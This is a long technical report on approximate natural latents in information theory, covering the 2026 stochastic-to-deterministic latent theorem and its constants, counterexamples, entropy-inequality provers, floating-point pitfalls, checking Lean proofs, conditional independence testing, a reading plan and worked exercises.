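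The theorem doesn't cover how W relates to V, but earlier results on natural latents do. Let s be the total stochastic error of V. Since V is a mediator and W is redundant, H(W|V) is at most (C + 1)s. W is also a mediator, so I(V;X,Y|W), the information V has about the observations beyond what W has, is at most (C + 1)s. If s is small enough, W therefore keeps almost all of V's information about X and Y and drops the noise.

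In the first version, C was 1771. Lorell expected the true value to be between about 2 and 5, because the largest ratio in his tests was about 1.838. Other people, also working with language models, lowered C to 698, then 517, then 96. A further Lean proof combining work by several of them brings it below 7. For binary X and Y, a separate Lean proof gives a factor of 2.

The lower bound on C rose at the same time, from 1.838 to 1.948 and then 1.96. An explicit distribution on 30 points around a circle later raised it above 2. The proof uses exact fractions and interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors, but it hasn't been formalized in Lean. The best constant for general variables is therefore between 2 and 7, and it is larger than the one for binary variables, which the searches over two and three values had not revealed.

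The coin batches suggest why variables with many values do worse. Let V be the average of the two batches' proportions of heads, plus normal noise with 0.87 times the standard deviation of the difference between them. Each of its three errors is ½ log (4/3), or 0.21 bits, for a total of 0.62 bits. The rounded proportion had a total of 1.25 bits, about twice as much. A function has to put sharp boundaries between its values, and two batches near a boundary often fall on opposite sides of it, while a random latent can blur the boundaries. This doesn't prove that C is at least 2, because some other function of the two batches might have a smaller total error than rounding.

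There is also a Lean proof for more than two observed variables, with a factor that depends on the number of variables. Its author credits most of it to the language model GPT-5.6. The first published version covered only weak redundancy, but the current one also covers strong redundancy, in which each variable alone nearly determines the latent, and the cases in between.

### Why the theorem adds the errors

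It would be more useful to bound the redundancy errors separately, without letting the mediation error get worse. That version is false, and the noisy bit at q = 0.1 shows why. Let V reveal X with probability 0.01 and otherwise be blank. Its errors are

- I(X;Y|V) = 0.99 × 0.531 = 0.526 bits
- I(V;X|Y) = 0.01 × 0.469 = 0.0047 bits
- I(V;Y|X) = 0.

We want a function W of (X, Y) with a mediation error of at most 0.526 bits. A constant W has an error of 0.531 bits, which is slightly too large.

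Any other W has much larger redundancy errors. The four possible pairs, in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0), form a ring in which neighbouring pairs share a value of X or of Y. Suppose W takes different values at (0,0) and (0,1). Then, given X = 0, the uncertainty about W is h(0.1) = 0.469 bits. X is 0 half the time, so this adds 0.235 bits to H(W|X). Separating any other two neighbours adds the same amount to either H(W|X) or H(W|Y). Splitting a ring takes at least two cuts, so a non-constant W separates at least two pairs of neighbours, and its redundancy errors add up to at least 0.469 bits. A copy of X attains this value.

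The deterministic redundancy error is therefore 100 times the stochastic one. If V reveals X with probability λ, the factor is 1/λ, so no constant multiple of the stochastic error bounds the deterministic error for every λ.

Using the sum of the errors avoids this problem, since V has a total error of 0.530 bits and the copy of X has 0.469. Allowing another 0.0053 bits of mediation error would also avoid it, because that allows the constant to be used, which has no redundancy error. If the mediation error may grow by a factor of K, the ratio of redundancy errors in this family is at most K/(K − 1), or 2 when K is 2. It is an open question whether a bound of this kind holds for all distributions, and whether the theorem holds when both sums give mediation a different weight from redundancy.

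The failure arises because a random latent can be a random choice between two functions, and its errors are then averages of the two functions' errors. A single function can't average errors this way, so it may be unable to match a given mediation error without overshooting.

If V has a mediation error of 0.1 bits and almost no redundancy error, the theorem with C = 7 still allows W to have redundancy errors of up to 0.7 bits. The bounty question concerned the largest of the three errors rather than their sum. If each error of V is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so the theorem gives W a total error of at most 3Cε.

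### What the constant means in practice

A constant or a copy is always available, so the theorem adds something new only if Cs is smaller than their errors. For a fair bit and its noisy copy, one of the two always has a total error of at most half a bit. The theorem improves on that only if s is below 0.0003 bits with C = 1771, 0.07 bits with C = 7, or 0.25 bits with the binary factor of 2.

For the two batches of 1,000 tosses, a constant has a total error of 3.9 bits. The noisy average has an error of 0.62 bits, and multiplying by 7 gives a bound of 4.4 bits, which is worse than the constant's error. For batches of a million tosses, a constant has an error of 8.9 bits, so the 4.4-bit bound is an improvement, although rounding achieves about 1.25 bits. With C = 1771, the bound is about 1,100 bits, and each batch would need about 2^2200 tosses before the bound fell below the constant's error.

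At smaller errors, the improvement changes what one can conclude. Suppose V has a total error of 0.001 bits. With C = 7, W has an error of at most 0.007 bits, so someone who sees only X can guess W and be wrong at most 0.5 per cent of the time. Any other agent's latent that mediates between X and Y also determines W to within 0.007 bits plus its own mediation error. With C = 1771, the bound is 1.8 bits, which is more than the maximum entropy of a yes-or-no latent (1 bit).

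The theorem also gives no method for finding W. Trying every function is practical only for very small systems. If X and Y have three values each, there are 21,147 ways to group the nine pairs, and with four values each there are about 10 billion ways to group the sixteen. Lorell wants a simpler proof that constructs W, and he expects to learn more about the problem from a nearly tight bound than from a loose one.

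### Maximal redundant variables

In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell posed a stronger question in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*. It drops the mediation condition and covers every variable Γ that is redundant in the stochastic sense, with I(Γ;X|Y) and I(Γ;Y|X) at most ε. They asked whether a single variable Ω always captures the information that all such Γ carry about X and Y. Ω must itself be redundant, (X, Y) must nearly determine it, and I(Γ;X,Y|Ω) must be small for every such Γ, with all of these errors at most a small multiple of ε. A positive answer would also have settled the question about natural latents.

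In the exact case, Ω is the connected component from the double Markov property. A little noise can make this component constant, so the approximate version needs a different construction.

A commenter sketched a counterexample in which X contains n independent bits and Y contains a noisy copy of each, with a flip rate of 0.001. Each X_i is redundant with an error of h(0.001) = 0.0114 bits, which is the value used for ε. If the allowed multiple of ε is c, Ω must leave at most 0.0114c bits of uncertainty about every X_i. The commenter argued that Ω's own redundancy errors would then have to grow with n, but left the proof to others.

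The missing step follows from results in earlier sections. Because the n pairs are independent,

I(Ω;X|Y) ≥ Σ I(Ω;X_i|Y_i),

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. If both of Ω's redundancy errors are at most cε, then for some pair the two errors add up to at most 2cε/n. Every combination of X_i and Y_i has a probability of at least 0.0005, so the repaired intersection rule applies. As n grows, it makes Ω nearly independent of that X_i, which leaves almost a full bit of uncertainty about it. This contradicts the requirement as long as 0.0114c is less than 1. For a larger c, a lower flip rate gives the same contradiction.

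No fixed multiple of ε is enough, so the answer to the question as posed is no. The 2026 theorem isn't affected, because a natural latent for n noisy bits may have errors that grow with n, as long as the deterministic and stochastic errors grow together. The commenter suggested judging Ω by the fraction of its entropy that X and Y share instead of by a fixed error, or considering only variables with a sparse hierarchical structure. Whether a maximal redundant variable exists under either condition is still open.

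## Checking a claimed bound

The resampling claim of August 2025 had a written proof and had passed a numerical search before two readers found it false. A bound is worth checking in several different ways, starting with the one that takes the least work.

### Linear programming

A computer can often prove an inequality between entropies in seconds. Yeung devised the method, and he and Yan wrote a program for it, the Information Theoretic Inequality Prover (ITIP). Li (2021), in *An Automated Theorem Proving Framework for Information-Theoretic Results*, sets out how it works. The joint entropies become the unknowns of a linear programme. For three variables there are seven:

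H(X), H(Y), H(W), H(X,Y), H(X,W), H(Y,W), H(X,Y,W).

Every conditional entropy and mutual information is a sum of these with plus and minus signs. For example, I(X;Y|W) = H(X,W) + H(Y,W) − H(X,Y,W) − H(W). The constraints are Shannon's basic inequalities, and nine of them imply all the others:

- H(X|Y,W), H(Y|X,W) and H(W|X,Y) are at least 0.
- I(X;Y), I(X;W) and I(Y;W) are at least 0.
- I(X;Y|W), I(X;W|Y) and I(Y;W|X) are at least 0.

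As a test, take the inequality H(W) ≤ I(X;Y) + H(W|X) + H(W|Y), which an earlier proof used four times. In joint entropies, the right side minus the left is

H(X,W) + H(Y,W) − H(X,Y) − H(W).

The solver minimises this expression under the nine constraints. The minimum is 0, so the inequality is true. The solver also returns a weight for each constraint, here 1 for I(X;Y|W), 1 for H(W|X,Y) and 0 for the rest. These weights give a proof that anyone can check by hand, because I(X;Y|W) + H(W|X,Y) expands to the expression above.

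If we drop H(W|Y) from the right side, the difference has no lower bound, because doubling all the entropies doubles any violation. With H(X,Y,W) capped at one bit, the solver returns a point where the difference is −1 bit. A fair bit X, a copy W of X and a constant Y have exactly these entropies, so they are a real counterexample.

With three variables, failure always means the inequality is false. Every solution of the nine constraints is a non-negative weighted sum of eight patterns of entropies, and each pattern comes from a real distribution. In seven of them, one or more of the variables equal the same fair bit and the rest are constant. In the eighth, two variables are independent fair bits and the third records whether they differ. So a linear inequality between the entropies of three variables is true exactly when it holds in these eight cases.

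With four or more variables, a bound can fail this check and still be true, because some true inequalities, such as Zhang and Yeung's, don't follow from Shannon's. Adding a variable can help prove them. By the copy lemma, for any X and Y there is a variable U that has the same joint distribution with X as Y does, but is independent of Y given X. This is resampling again, with U drawn from P(Y|X). One copied variable is enough to prove Zhang and Yeung's inequality, and the programme then has 31 unknowns and 85 basic inequalities. Li notes that no algorithm can decide all inequalities with constraints, and that the question was still open for inequalities without constraints.

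The natural latent theorem of 2026 is a claim that a suitable W exists, and ITIP can't express claims of this kind. Li's program PSITIP can handle them, and it proved 32 of the 56 theorems in the first 14 chapters of a textbook on network information theory. But a proof of the natural latent theorem can't always pick W from among X, Y, V and their combinations. For example, suppose half the bits of X and Y match, the other half are independent, and V is the shared half plus ten random bits. The total stochastic error of V is zero, but each of those choices of W has a positive error.

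*Proving Information Inequalities by Gaussian Elimination* (2024) lists several successors to ITIP, including AITIP, which writes out a proof or gives hints for constructing a counterexample. *User Manual CAI version-1.0* (2019) mentions a method for disproving some inequalities by computer. Most of these tools use rounded numbers, so a reported minimum of −0.0000000001 may be zero. Converting the weights to exact fractions and checking the identity fixes this. *Extracting analytic proofs from numerically solved Shannon-type Inequalities* (2017) shows how to get from a numerical solution to a written proof, and the Gaussian elimination method avoids linear programming. Size is the other limit, since ten variables already need 1,023 unknowns and 11,530 inequalities.

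### Searching for counterexamples

If the linear programme fails, the next step is to search for a distribution that maximises the error in the conclusion divided by the error in the premises. The worst cases often have probabilities that an ordinary search misses. In the fire alarm example, the ratio reaches 10 only when the probability of a fire is about one in a trillion. Varying the logarithms of the probabilities, rather than the probabilities themselves, lets the search cover that range.

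The weights may also have to be very unequal. Wentworth and Lorell's version of the resampling counterexample sets two parameters to 10^(−90) and 10^(−91), and a third, the ratio r, to 20 million. Some failures appear only with large alphabets. In the parabola example, the ratio is about q/log q, where q is the number of values each coordinate can take, so a search over binary variables would not find this failure.

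Checking the natural latent conjecture requires one search inside another, because its ratio compares the best deterministic latent with the best random one. Gillen and Harwood used an outer search over pairs of three-valued variables and an inner search for the best latents. Most of the largest ratios were close to 1.79, and the few larger ones came from inner searches that had stopped at poor local minima. An inner search that misses the best deterministic latent makes the ratio too high and raises a false alarm, while missing the best random latent makes it too low and can hide a counterexample. For three-valued variables, a computer can avoid the false alarms by trying every grouping of the nine pairs of values.

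### Rounding errors

Ordinary floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, which isn't enough for some of these ratios. A coin with heads probability 0.500000001 has a divergence of 2 × 10^(−18) nats from a fair coin. The usual formula adds two terms of about 10^(−9) with opposite signs. Rounding can change each term by around 5 × 10^(−17), which is 25 times the true answer, so the computed divergence may be zero or negative, and a ratio with that divergence as its denominator is meaningless.

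After a few such false alarms, people learn to ignore extreme ratios, including real ones, as Wentworth and Lorell did. One of the two readers who reported the flaw also spent a day looking for a numerical error in the code before taking the result seriously.

Arithmetic with more digits solves most of the problem, but the software can have faults too. Gillen and Harwood moved to sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, but found that it occasionally lost precision without warning and then switched to Mathematica. A simple safeguard is to compute the ratio with 50 digits and with 100, then compare the results. Interval arithmetic is a stronger safeguard because it gives guaranteed upper and lower limits on the ratio.

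An entropy inequality can be checked exactly if all the probabilities are fractions with a common denominator N. It then has the form Σ (n_i/N) log r_i ≥ 0, where the n_i are whole numbers and the r_i are fractions. This holds if and only if the product of the r_i^(n_i) is at least 1, which a computer can decide using only whole-number arithmetic.

Symbolic calculation can also give a limit. A single distribution with a ratio of 10 rules out a factor of 9 but not 11. Wentworth and Lorell's limiting formula, 5(r + 1)/11, grows without bound as r increases, so it rules out every constant factor.

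### Sum or maximum

Two people can compute different ratios from the same distribution if one divides by the sum of the premise errors and the other by the largest one. For example, someone who tried to reproduce the ratio of 9.77 from one of Gillen and Harwood's resampling examples got about 3.4, and the choice of denominator explained the whole difference.

For k premises, the sum of the errors lies between the largest error and k times the largest. A bound of C times the largest error therefore implies a bound of C times the sum, but a bound of C times the sum implies only kC times the largest. If the conclusion also contains several errors, it matters in the same way whether the bound is on their sum or on the largest. A bound that multiplies errors by a constant is the same in bits and nats, but in a bound with a square root, such as Pinsker's, the constant depends on the unit.

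### What a Lean proof certifies

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. This protects against mistakes in the programs that help write proofs, but a bug elsewhere in Lean can still make Lean report success on a proof the kernel hasn't checked. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that a successful check establishes the encoded statement relative to the kernel, the definitions, the imported results and the axioms. People still have to judge whether the encoded statement means what its author intended.

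*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a computer could confirm the fault, such as a counterexample to the statement or assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Other statements had lost a hypothesis or part of the conclusion when they were translated into Lean.

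One hazard they describe is serious for information theory. Lean assigns a value to every expression, and it sets both division by zero and the logarithm of zero to zero. Suppose someone defines KL divergence as the usual sum. For a fair coin P and a coin Q that always lands heads, D(P||Q) should be infinite, but in Lean the heads term is −½ bit and the tails term is 0, so the sum is −½ bit. Conditional mutual information avoids this problem because the product distribution in its denominator is never zero where P is positive.

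A reader also has to check the order of the quantifiers, because the kernel would accept a proof with either order. In the natural latent theorem, one constant C works for every distribution. A weaker version, in which C could depend on the distribution, would follow from the exact case and the fact that some latent attains the smallest total error.

Language models don't reliably catch such mistakes. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean project on statistical learning theory, an AI system trying to prove three false statements failed to catch them in several rounds of review. It kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing larger rewrites until a person constructed explicit counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends reviewing each statement before attempting a proof, and suspecting the statement if a gap in the proof persists. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), whose Lean code was also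 written with an AI assistant, similarly advises checking the assumptions and the conclusion.

The manual for Lean describes further checks on the proof itself. The editor marks a theorem as proved even if it depends on another theorem with a gap. Listing the axioms exposes this, because Lean records a gap as an extra axiom. An ordinary proof should use at most three standard axioms, which concern logically equivalent statements, choice and equivalence classes. A fourth entry may instead mean that the proof relies on compiled code that the kernel hasn't checked. The manual also suggests replaying the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches some bugs in how Lean handles them. It also matters to use an up-to-date version, because before version 4.20.0 a bug let one command report success without the ordinary kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this bug affected at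 least three proofs claimed for the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and for high-risk cases it recommends Lean's *Comparator*. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file, leaving a gap for the proof. According to its documentation, the tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that it proves the same statement from permitted axioms, and rechecks it with the kernel. It can also use a second, independently written kernel. It can't check whether the trusted statement is the right one, and a person must review any definition the file leaves for the solver to fill in. For example, a solver asked to find the best constant C could define it as "the smallest constant that works" and prove nothing useful.

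Lorell's proof of the natural latent theorem has passed several of these checks. Before he published it, another researcher had written a Lean statement of the conjecture without using AI. That researcher then derived that statement from Lorell's proof with a little connecting code and ran the result through comparator, so a misstatement would now have to be in both versions. Other readers examined the main statement and its definitions and found them correct.

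When the constant fell to 698, a reader posted an audit by the language model Claude Opus 5, which had rebuilt the project from a clean copy. It found no gaps and no axioms beyond the three standard ones, but the main theorems still had the old constant of 1771, and the new one appeared only in a supporting result. The first version of the extension to more than two observed variables had a more serious mismatch, because it covered weak redundancy and its author had meant to cover strong redundancy. The kernel accepted the proof because it was valid.

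### What data can certify

A proof can show that a conclusion follows from a small slack, but checking whether the slack is small in a real system requires data. If Z is continuous, data alone can't show that X and Y are independent given Z, or that they aren't. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that a test with a false-alarm rate of at most α for every conditionally independent distribution detects any dependent distribution with probability at most α. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random with probability α. This holds for any sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

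To see why, suppose X is a bit and X and Y are dependent given Z. Divide the range of Z into very many tiny intervals, and fix a value of X in advance for each, drawn with the right probability for that Z. Then Z determines X, so X and Y are exactly independent given Z. But if no two observations fall in the same interval, the sample looks just like one from the original distribution. A valid test must rarely report dependence for any of these fixed assignments, so it must rarely report dependence for the original distribution either.

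Without further assumptions, no finite sample can certify that the slack, I(X;Y|Z), is below one bit. Suppose X is a fair bit independent of Z, the range of Z is divided into intervals, each interval has a fixed, randomly chosen bit, and Y records whether X differs from the bit for Z's interval. Then I(X;Y|Z) is one bit, but in any sample with no two values of Z in the same interval, all three variables look independent.

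Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts X and Y from Z and checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It is valid if the predictions are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors, each excluding the noise that no prediction can remove, shrinks faster than 1/n for n observations. The test can miss dependence that leaves the prediction errors uncorrelated.

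If Z has finitely many values, values repeat and general tests become possible. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, studied how many observations it takes to tell exact conditional independence from a distribution at least ε away from it in total variation, with a probability of at least 2/3 of being right. For binary X and Y and k values of Z, the number is proportional to

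max(√k/ε², min(k^(7/8)/ε, k^(6/7)/ε^(8/7))).

The test uses only values of Z that appear at least four times in the sample. There is a proof that no test can reduce the required sample size by more than a constant factor. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a sample size of about 4,300 when Z has 1,024 possible values and about 1.8 million when Z has a million, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. If X, Y and Z each have k possible values and ε is fixed at a small enough level, the required sample size grows as k^(7/4).

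In *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) measure the slack as conditional mutual information instead. For binary X and Y, their upper bound on the number of samples simplifies to min(k^(7/8)/ε, k^(6/7)/ε^(8/7)), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With 1,024 values of Z and a slack of 0.01, this expression is about 43,000. They conjecture that their general bound is the best possible, but have proved it only for some ranges of the alphabet sizes and the slack.

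These tests may give either answer when a distribution's slack is positive but below ε. Passing is therefore evidence that the slack is below ε, but failing shows only that it isn't zero, which was probably already known. The tests also need observations of all three variables, so the mediation error of an unobserved latent has to come from a model unless the latent is a known function of X and Y. The deterministic latent in the 2026 theorem would be such a function if someone could construct it.

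## What to study, and in what order

No single textbook covers approximate sufficiency and approximate conditional independence. The material comes from information theory, graphical models and mathematical statistics, and most of the work on natural latents is in forum posts, some of which are wrong. How much to read depends on the task. You need little more than the chain rule to track an error through a proof, but proving a general result about deficiency takes measure theory.

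### Entropy and divergence

Chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas's *Elements of Information Theory* (second edition, 2006) is the usual place to learn the entropy identities. It covers the chain rules, the data-processing inequality, sufficient statistics and Fano's inequality, mostly as exact statements, and has plenty of exercises. The book's continuity bound for entropy comes much later, in chapter 17, and is looser than the sharp bound. For two distributions on 2^20 values at a total variation distance of 0.01, it allows the entropies to differ by 0.51 bits, while the sharp bound allows 0.28. Readers who want a free book can use chapters 2 and 8 of MacKay's textbook, which is on his website.

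For divergences, the best modern source is Polyanskiy and Wu (2025), in *Information Theory*, a hardback of 748 pages with over 210 exercises. A draft from November 2023, Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, is free for personal use and has the same 33 chapters. These are the parts of the draft to read:

- Section 2.5 has the chain rule and data processing for KL divergence.
- Sections 3.4 to 3.6 cover conditional independence, sufficiency and Fano's inequality.
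- Sections 7.4 to 7.6 explain how to find the best possible inequality between two divergences, including KL divergence and total variation.
- Sections 33.2 and 33.3 cover contraction, for one channel and then for a network.

Anyone who needs only contraction can read the 2015 survey by Polyanskiy and Wu instead. The book has no chapter on Le Cam's deficiency. Chapter 31 includes a different idea, "Le Cam's two-point method", which is a way to prove that no estimator can be very accurate. Section 4.5, on the continuity of divergence, covers limits rather than numerical continuity bounds. The short proof by Berta and colleagues is a better source for those bounds.

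### Information inequalities and conditional independence

Someone who wants to know which entropy inequalities are true, and which ones a computer can prove, should read *Information Theory and Network Coding* (Yeung, 2008). Chapter 3 introduces the I-Measure, which treats entropies as areas in a diagram of overlapping regions. The diagrams make identities quick to find, but the region that three variables share can have a negative area, such as minus half a bit for two fair coin tosses and their sum. Chapter 12 applies the I-Measure to Markov chains and networks, and chapters 13 to 15 cover Shannon's inequalities, the ITIP program and the inequalities that Shannon's don't imply.

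The e-book is free only through a subscribing institution, but Yeung's page for it links to slides, an online course, errata and a three-part short course on Markov structures. Chapter numbers differ in his 2002 book, *A First Course in Information Theory*, where the I-Measure is chapter 6. Chapter 3 of Csiszár and Körner's *Information Theory* is a shorter alternative that covers the formal properties of entropy in 14 pages.

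Chapter 3 of Lauritzen's *Graphical Models* (1996) covers the rules of conditional independence in enough detail for most purposes. It states the semi-graphoid axioms and the intersection rule, then connects them to directed and undirected graphs. Studený's *Probabilistic Conditional Independence Structures* (2005) goes much further and examines which sets of independences can hold together. Both books deal with exact independence. For the sizes of the errors, Kenig's paper on graphical models is the next to read, followed by Kenig and Suciu's paper on which implications relax. Yeung's book predates both papers, so it doesn't cover them.

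### Comparison of experiments

Mariucci's review is best read before the large books. Section 2 defines deficiency and relates it to risk, section 3 collects tools for bounding it, and section 5 goes through a proof that estimating a density is asymptotically equivalent to observing a curve in noise. The review's statement of the randomisation criterion has two slips to correct, which an earlier section of this report describes.

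The most useful tool in section 3 is the Hellinger distance H, because total variation is at most H and, for independent observations, H² for the whole record is at most the sum of the H² for each observation. The review also gives an exact formula for H between two normal distributions. With these results, many questions about deficiency become short calculations, including the last exercise below.

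The notes by Delatte are only seven pages long, and they cite the exact theorems to look up in the advanced books. They also add two ideas:

- Two experiments are equivalent exactly when their likelihood ratios have the same distributions. This can replace the search for a kernel in each direction.
- In a weaker kind of convergence, the Le Cam distance has to go to zero only for each finite set of parameter values. Many limit theorems in statistics use this version. It guarantees less about decisions unless the parameter has finitely many values, in which case the two kinds of convergence coincide.

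Torgersen's *Comparison of Statistical Experiments* (1991) comes next, and Delatte cites its result 6.4.4 for the randomisation criterion. Le Cam's *Asymptotic Methods in Statistical Decision Theory* (1986) should come last. To avoid technical problems with kernels, Le Cam replaced them with a more general kind of randomisation and eventually did without sample spaces. This makes the book hard to read for anyone who hasn't already seen the simpler version. Mariucci and Delatte avoid these problems by restricting the experiments they consider, and every example with finitely many outcomes satisfies their restrictions.

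### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* by Wentworth and Lorell, in the version dated 5 September 2025, is the place to start. Its main proof is a series of diagrams, so it helps to first read appendices A and B, which prove the rules for combining graphs. The theorems use only these rules, so the error in the resampling proof doesn't affect them. The paper leaves out stochastic latents.

An older version by Wentworth and Lorell, dated 17 March 2025, has the same title and is still online. Besides the date, the abstract is the quickest way to tell them apart. The question in the newer abstract is when one agent's latents are "a function of" the other's, while in the older one it is when they "can be faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's.

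Of the earlier posts, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* is the most useful, because its proofs are short and it uses the same definitions as the paper. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* explains how to construct a latent from the data. Readers should test any approximate guarantee for resampling on the fire alarm example before relying on it. *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (Lorell, 2026) states the 2026 theorem but gives no proof in ordinary prose.

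The table gives the status of the posts connected with the failed proof.

| Post | Status | What to read it for |
|---|---|---|
| *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* | false; the copy on the mirror site GreaterWrong has no warning at the top | the comments, which have the counterexamples and a valid theorem |
| *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* | proof withdrawn, with a notice at the top; the 2026 theorem proves the conjecture with a different constant | the definitions and the Pareto argument |
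| *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* | an edit of August 2025 reports that its authors had claimed the earlier bounty, but their claim relied on the withdrawn proof | the question about maximal redundant variables |
| *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* | stands | a bound that survives resampling |
| Lorell | stands; the constant of 1771 in the post is out of date | the statement of the theorem |

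A comment on the withdrawn post also has an everyday example of a stochastic latent. Cold weather fogs a mirror and gives people goose pimples. Given the temperature, the two are nearly independent, and someone who has seen the mirror learns little more about the temperature from their skin. Neither sign reveals the exact temperature, but both may reveal whether it is below some threshold, which is the deterministic latent. Another commenter pointed out that this latent works only if fog and goose pimples begin at about the same temperature.

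### A short route and a longer one

The short route takes about four weeks of part-time study and requires only discrete probability, logarithms and the idea of a convex function. It is enough to follow or check most proofs that use KL divergence.

| Week | Reading | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cover and Thomas, chapter 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Polyanskiy and Wu, sections 7.4 to 7.6 and 33.2; Kenig on the approximate axioms | 3 |
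| 3 | Mariucci, sections 1 to 3 | 5 |
| 4 | *Natural Latents*, starting with appendices A and B | 4 |

Polyanskiy and Wu write for advanced undergraduates and graduate students, so in week 2 it's reasonable to read every integral as a sum and skip the sections they mark with an asterisk.

The longer route takes about six months and also requires real analysis, linear programming and, for Torgersen and Le Cam, measure theory. It starts with chapters 1 to 7, 28 (on decision theory) and 33 of Polyanskiy and Wu. Yeung's chapters 12 to 15 come next, preferably with ITIP open, then Lauritzen and the two papers on approximate implication. Statisticians then go on to Torgersen, while people working on natural latents can skip Torgersen and Le Cam, read the posts in the table and learn enough Lean to read the statement of the 2026 theorem.

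### Exercises

Cambridge University Press provides a solutions manual for Polyanskiy and Wu's book only to instructors. The five exercises here include answers, which are in bits unless stated otherwise.

1. X is a fair bit. One reading of it is wrong with probability 0.1 and another, independently, with probability 0.2. How much information about X is lost by keeping only the better reading, and how much by keeping only the sum? Which summary gives better guesses?

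*Answer.* The pair carries 0.636 bits about X. The better reading alone loses 0.105 bits and the sum loses 0.028. The sum has less slack but gives worse guesses. A guess from the sum is wrong with probability 0.15, compared with 0.10 for a guess from either the better reading or the pair.

2. Suppose W is a function of X and Y. Show that H(W|X) is at most H(Y|X). Then find two functions of the noisy bit with q = 0.1, one that attains this limit and one that is not constant and stays below it.

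*Answer.* *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* expands H(X,Y,W) in two orders. Since X and Y determine W, this gives H(Y|X) = H(W|X) + H(Y|X,W). The last term can't be negative, so H(W|X) is at most H(Y|X). If W records whether X and Y differ, H(W|X) reaches this limit of 0.469 bits. If W is 1 only when both bits are 1, H(W|X) is 0.235 bits.

3. Which of these inequalities holds for all X, Y and W?

   (a) I(X;Y|W) ≤ I(X;Y) + H(W)

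   (b) I(X;Y|W) ≤ I(X;Y) + I(X;W) + I(Y;W)

*Answer.* Only (a) holds. By the chain rule, I(X;Y|W) ≤ I(X;Y,W) = I(X;Y) + I(X;W|Y), and the last term is at most H(W). For (b), let X and Y be independent fair bits and let W indicate whether they differ. Then the left side is one bit and the right side is zero. ITIP should prove (a) but not (b).

4. Take the earlier example of the coin medians, but let the second batch have 4,000 tosses. W is still the median of the first batch of 1,000, and V is the coin's bias. What is the bound on H(W|V) if you track the two redundancy errors separately, and what is it if you count the larger one twice? What happens as the second batch grows?

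*Answer.* The difference between the two proportions of heads has a standard deviation of √(1/4000 + 1/16000) = 0.0177 when the bias is near one half. Multiplying by 2.61, as before, gives H(W|Y) ≈ 0.046 bits. Since H(W|X) is zero, this is the bound with separate errors. Counting the error twice gives 0.092 bits. As the second batch grows, the separate bound approaches the true value of 0.041 bits, while the doubled bound approaches twice that value.

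5. Experiment E consists of 100 independent normal readings of an unknown number θ, each with a standard deviation of 1.01. In experiment F the standard deviation is 1. Bound the Le Cam distance using Mariucci's formula for the Hellinger distance, then find a kernel that gives a bound at least ten times smaller.

*Answer.* For one reading, H² is 0.0000495. For 100 readings it is at most 0.00495, so the Le Cam distance is at most √0.00495 = 0.070. This bound uses the readings unchanged, and changing them gives a better one. Adding a little noise to each of F's readings reproduces E exactly. In the other direction, we can keep only the average of E's readings and draw 100 new readings that have this average and the spread of F. The only error is that the average has a standard deviation of 0.101 instead of 0.1. The total variation distance between those two normal distributions is 0.0048, so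 the Le Cam distance is at most 0.0048.
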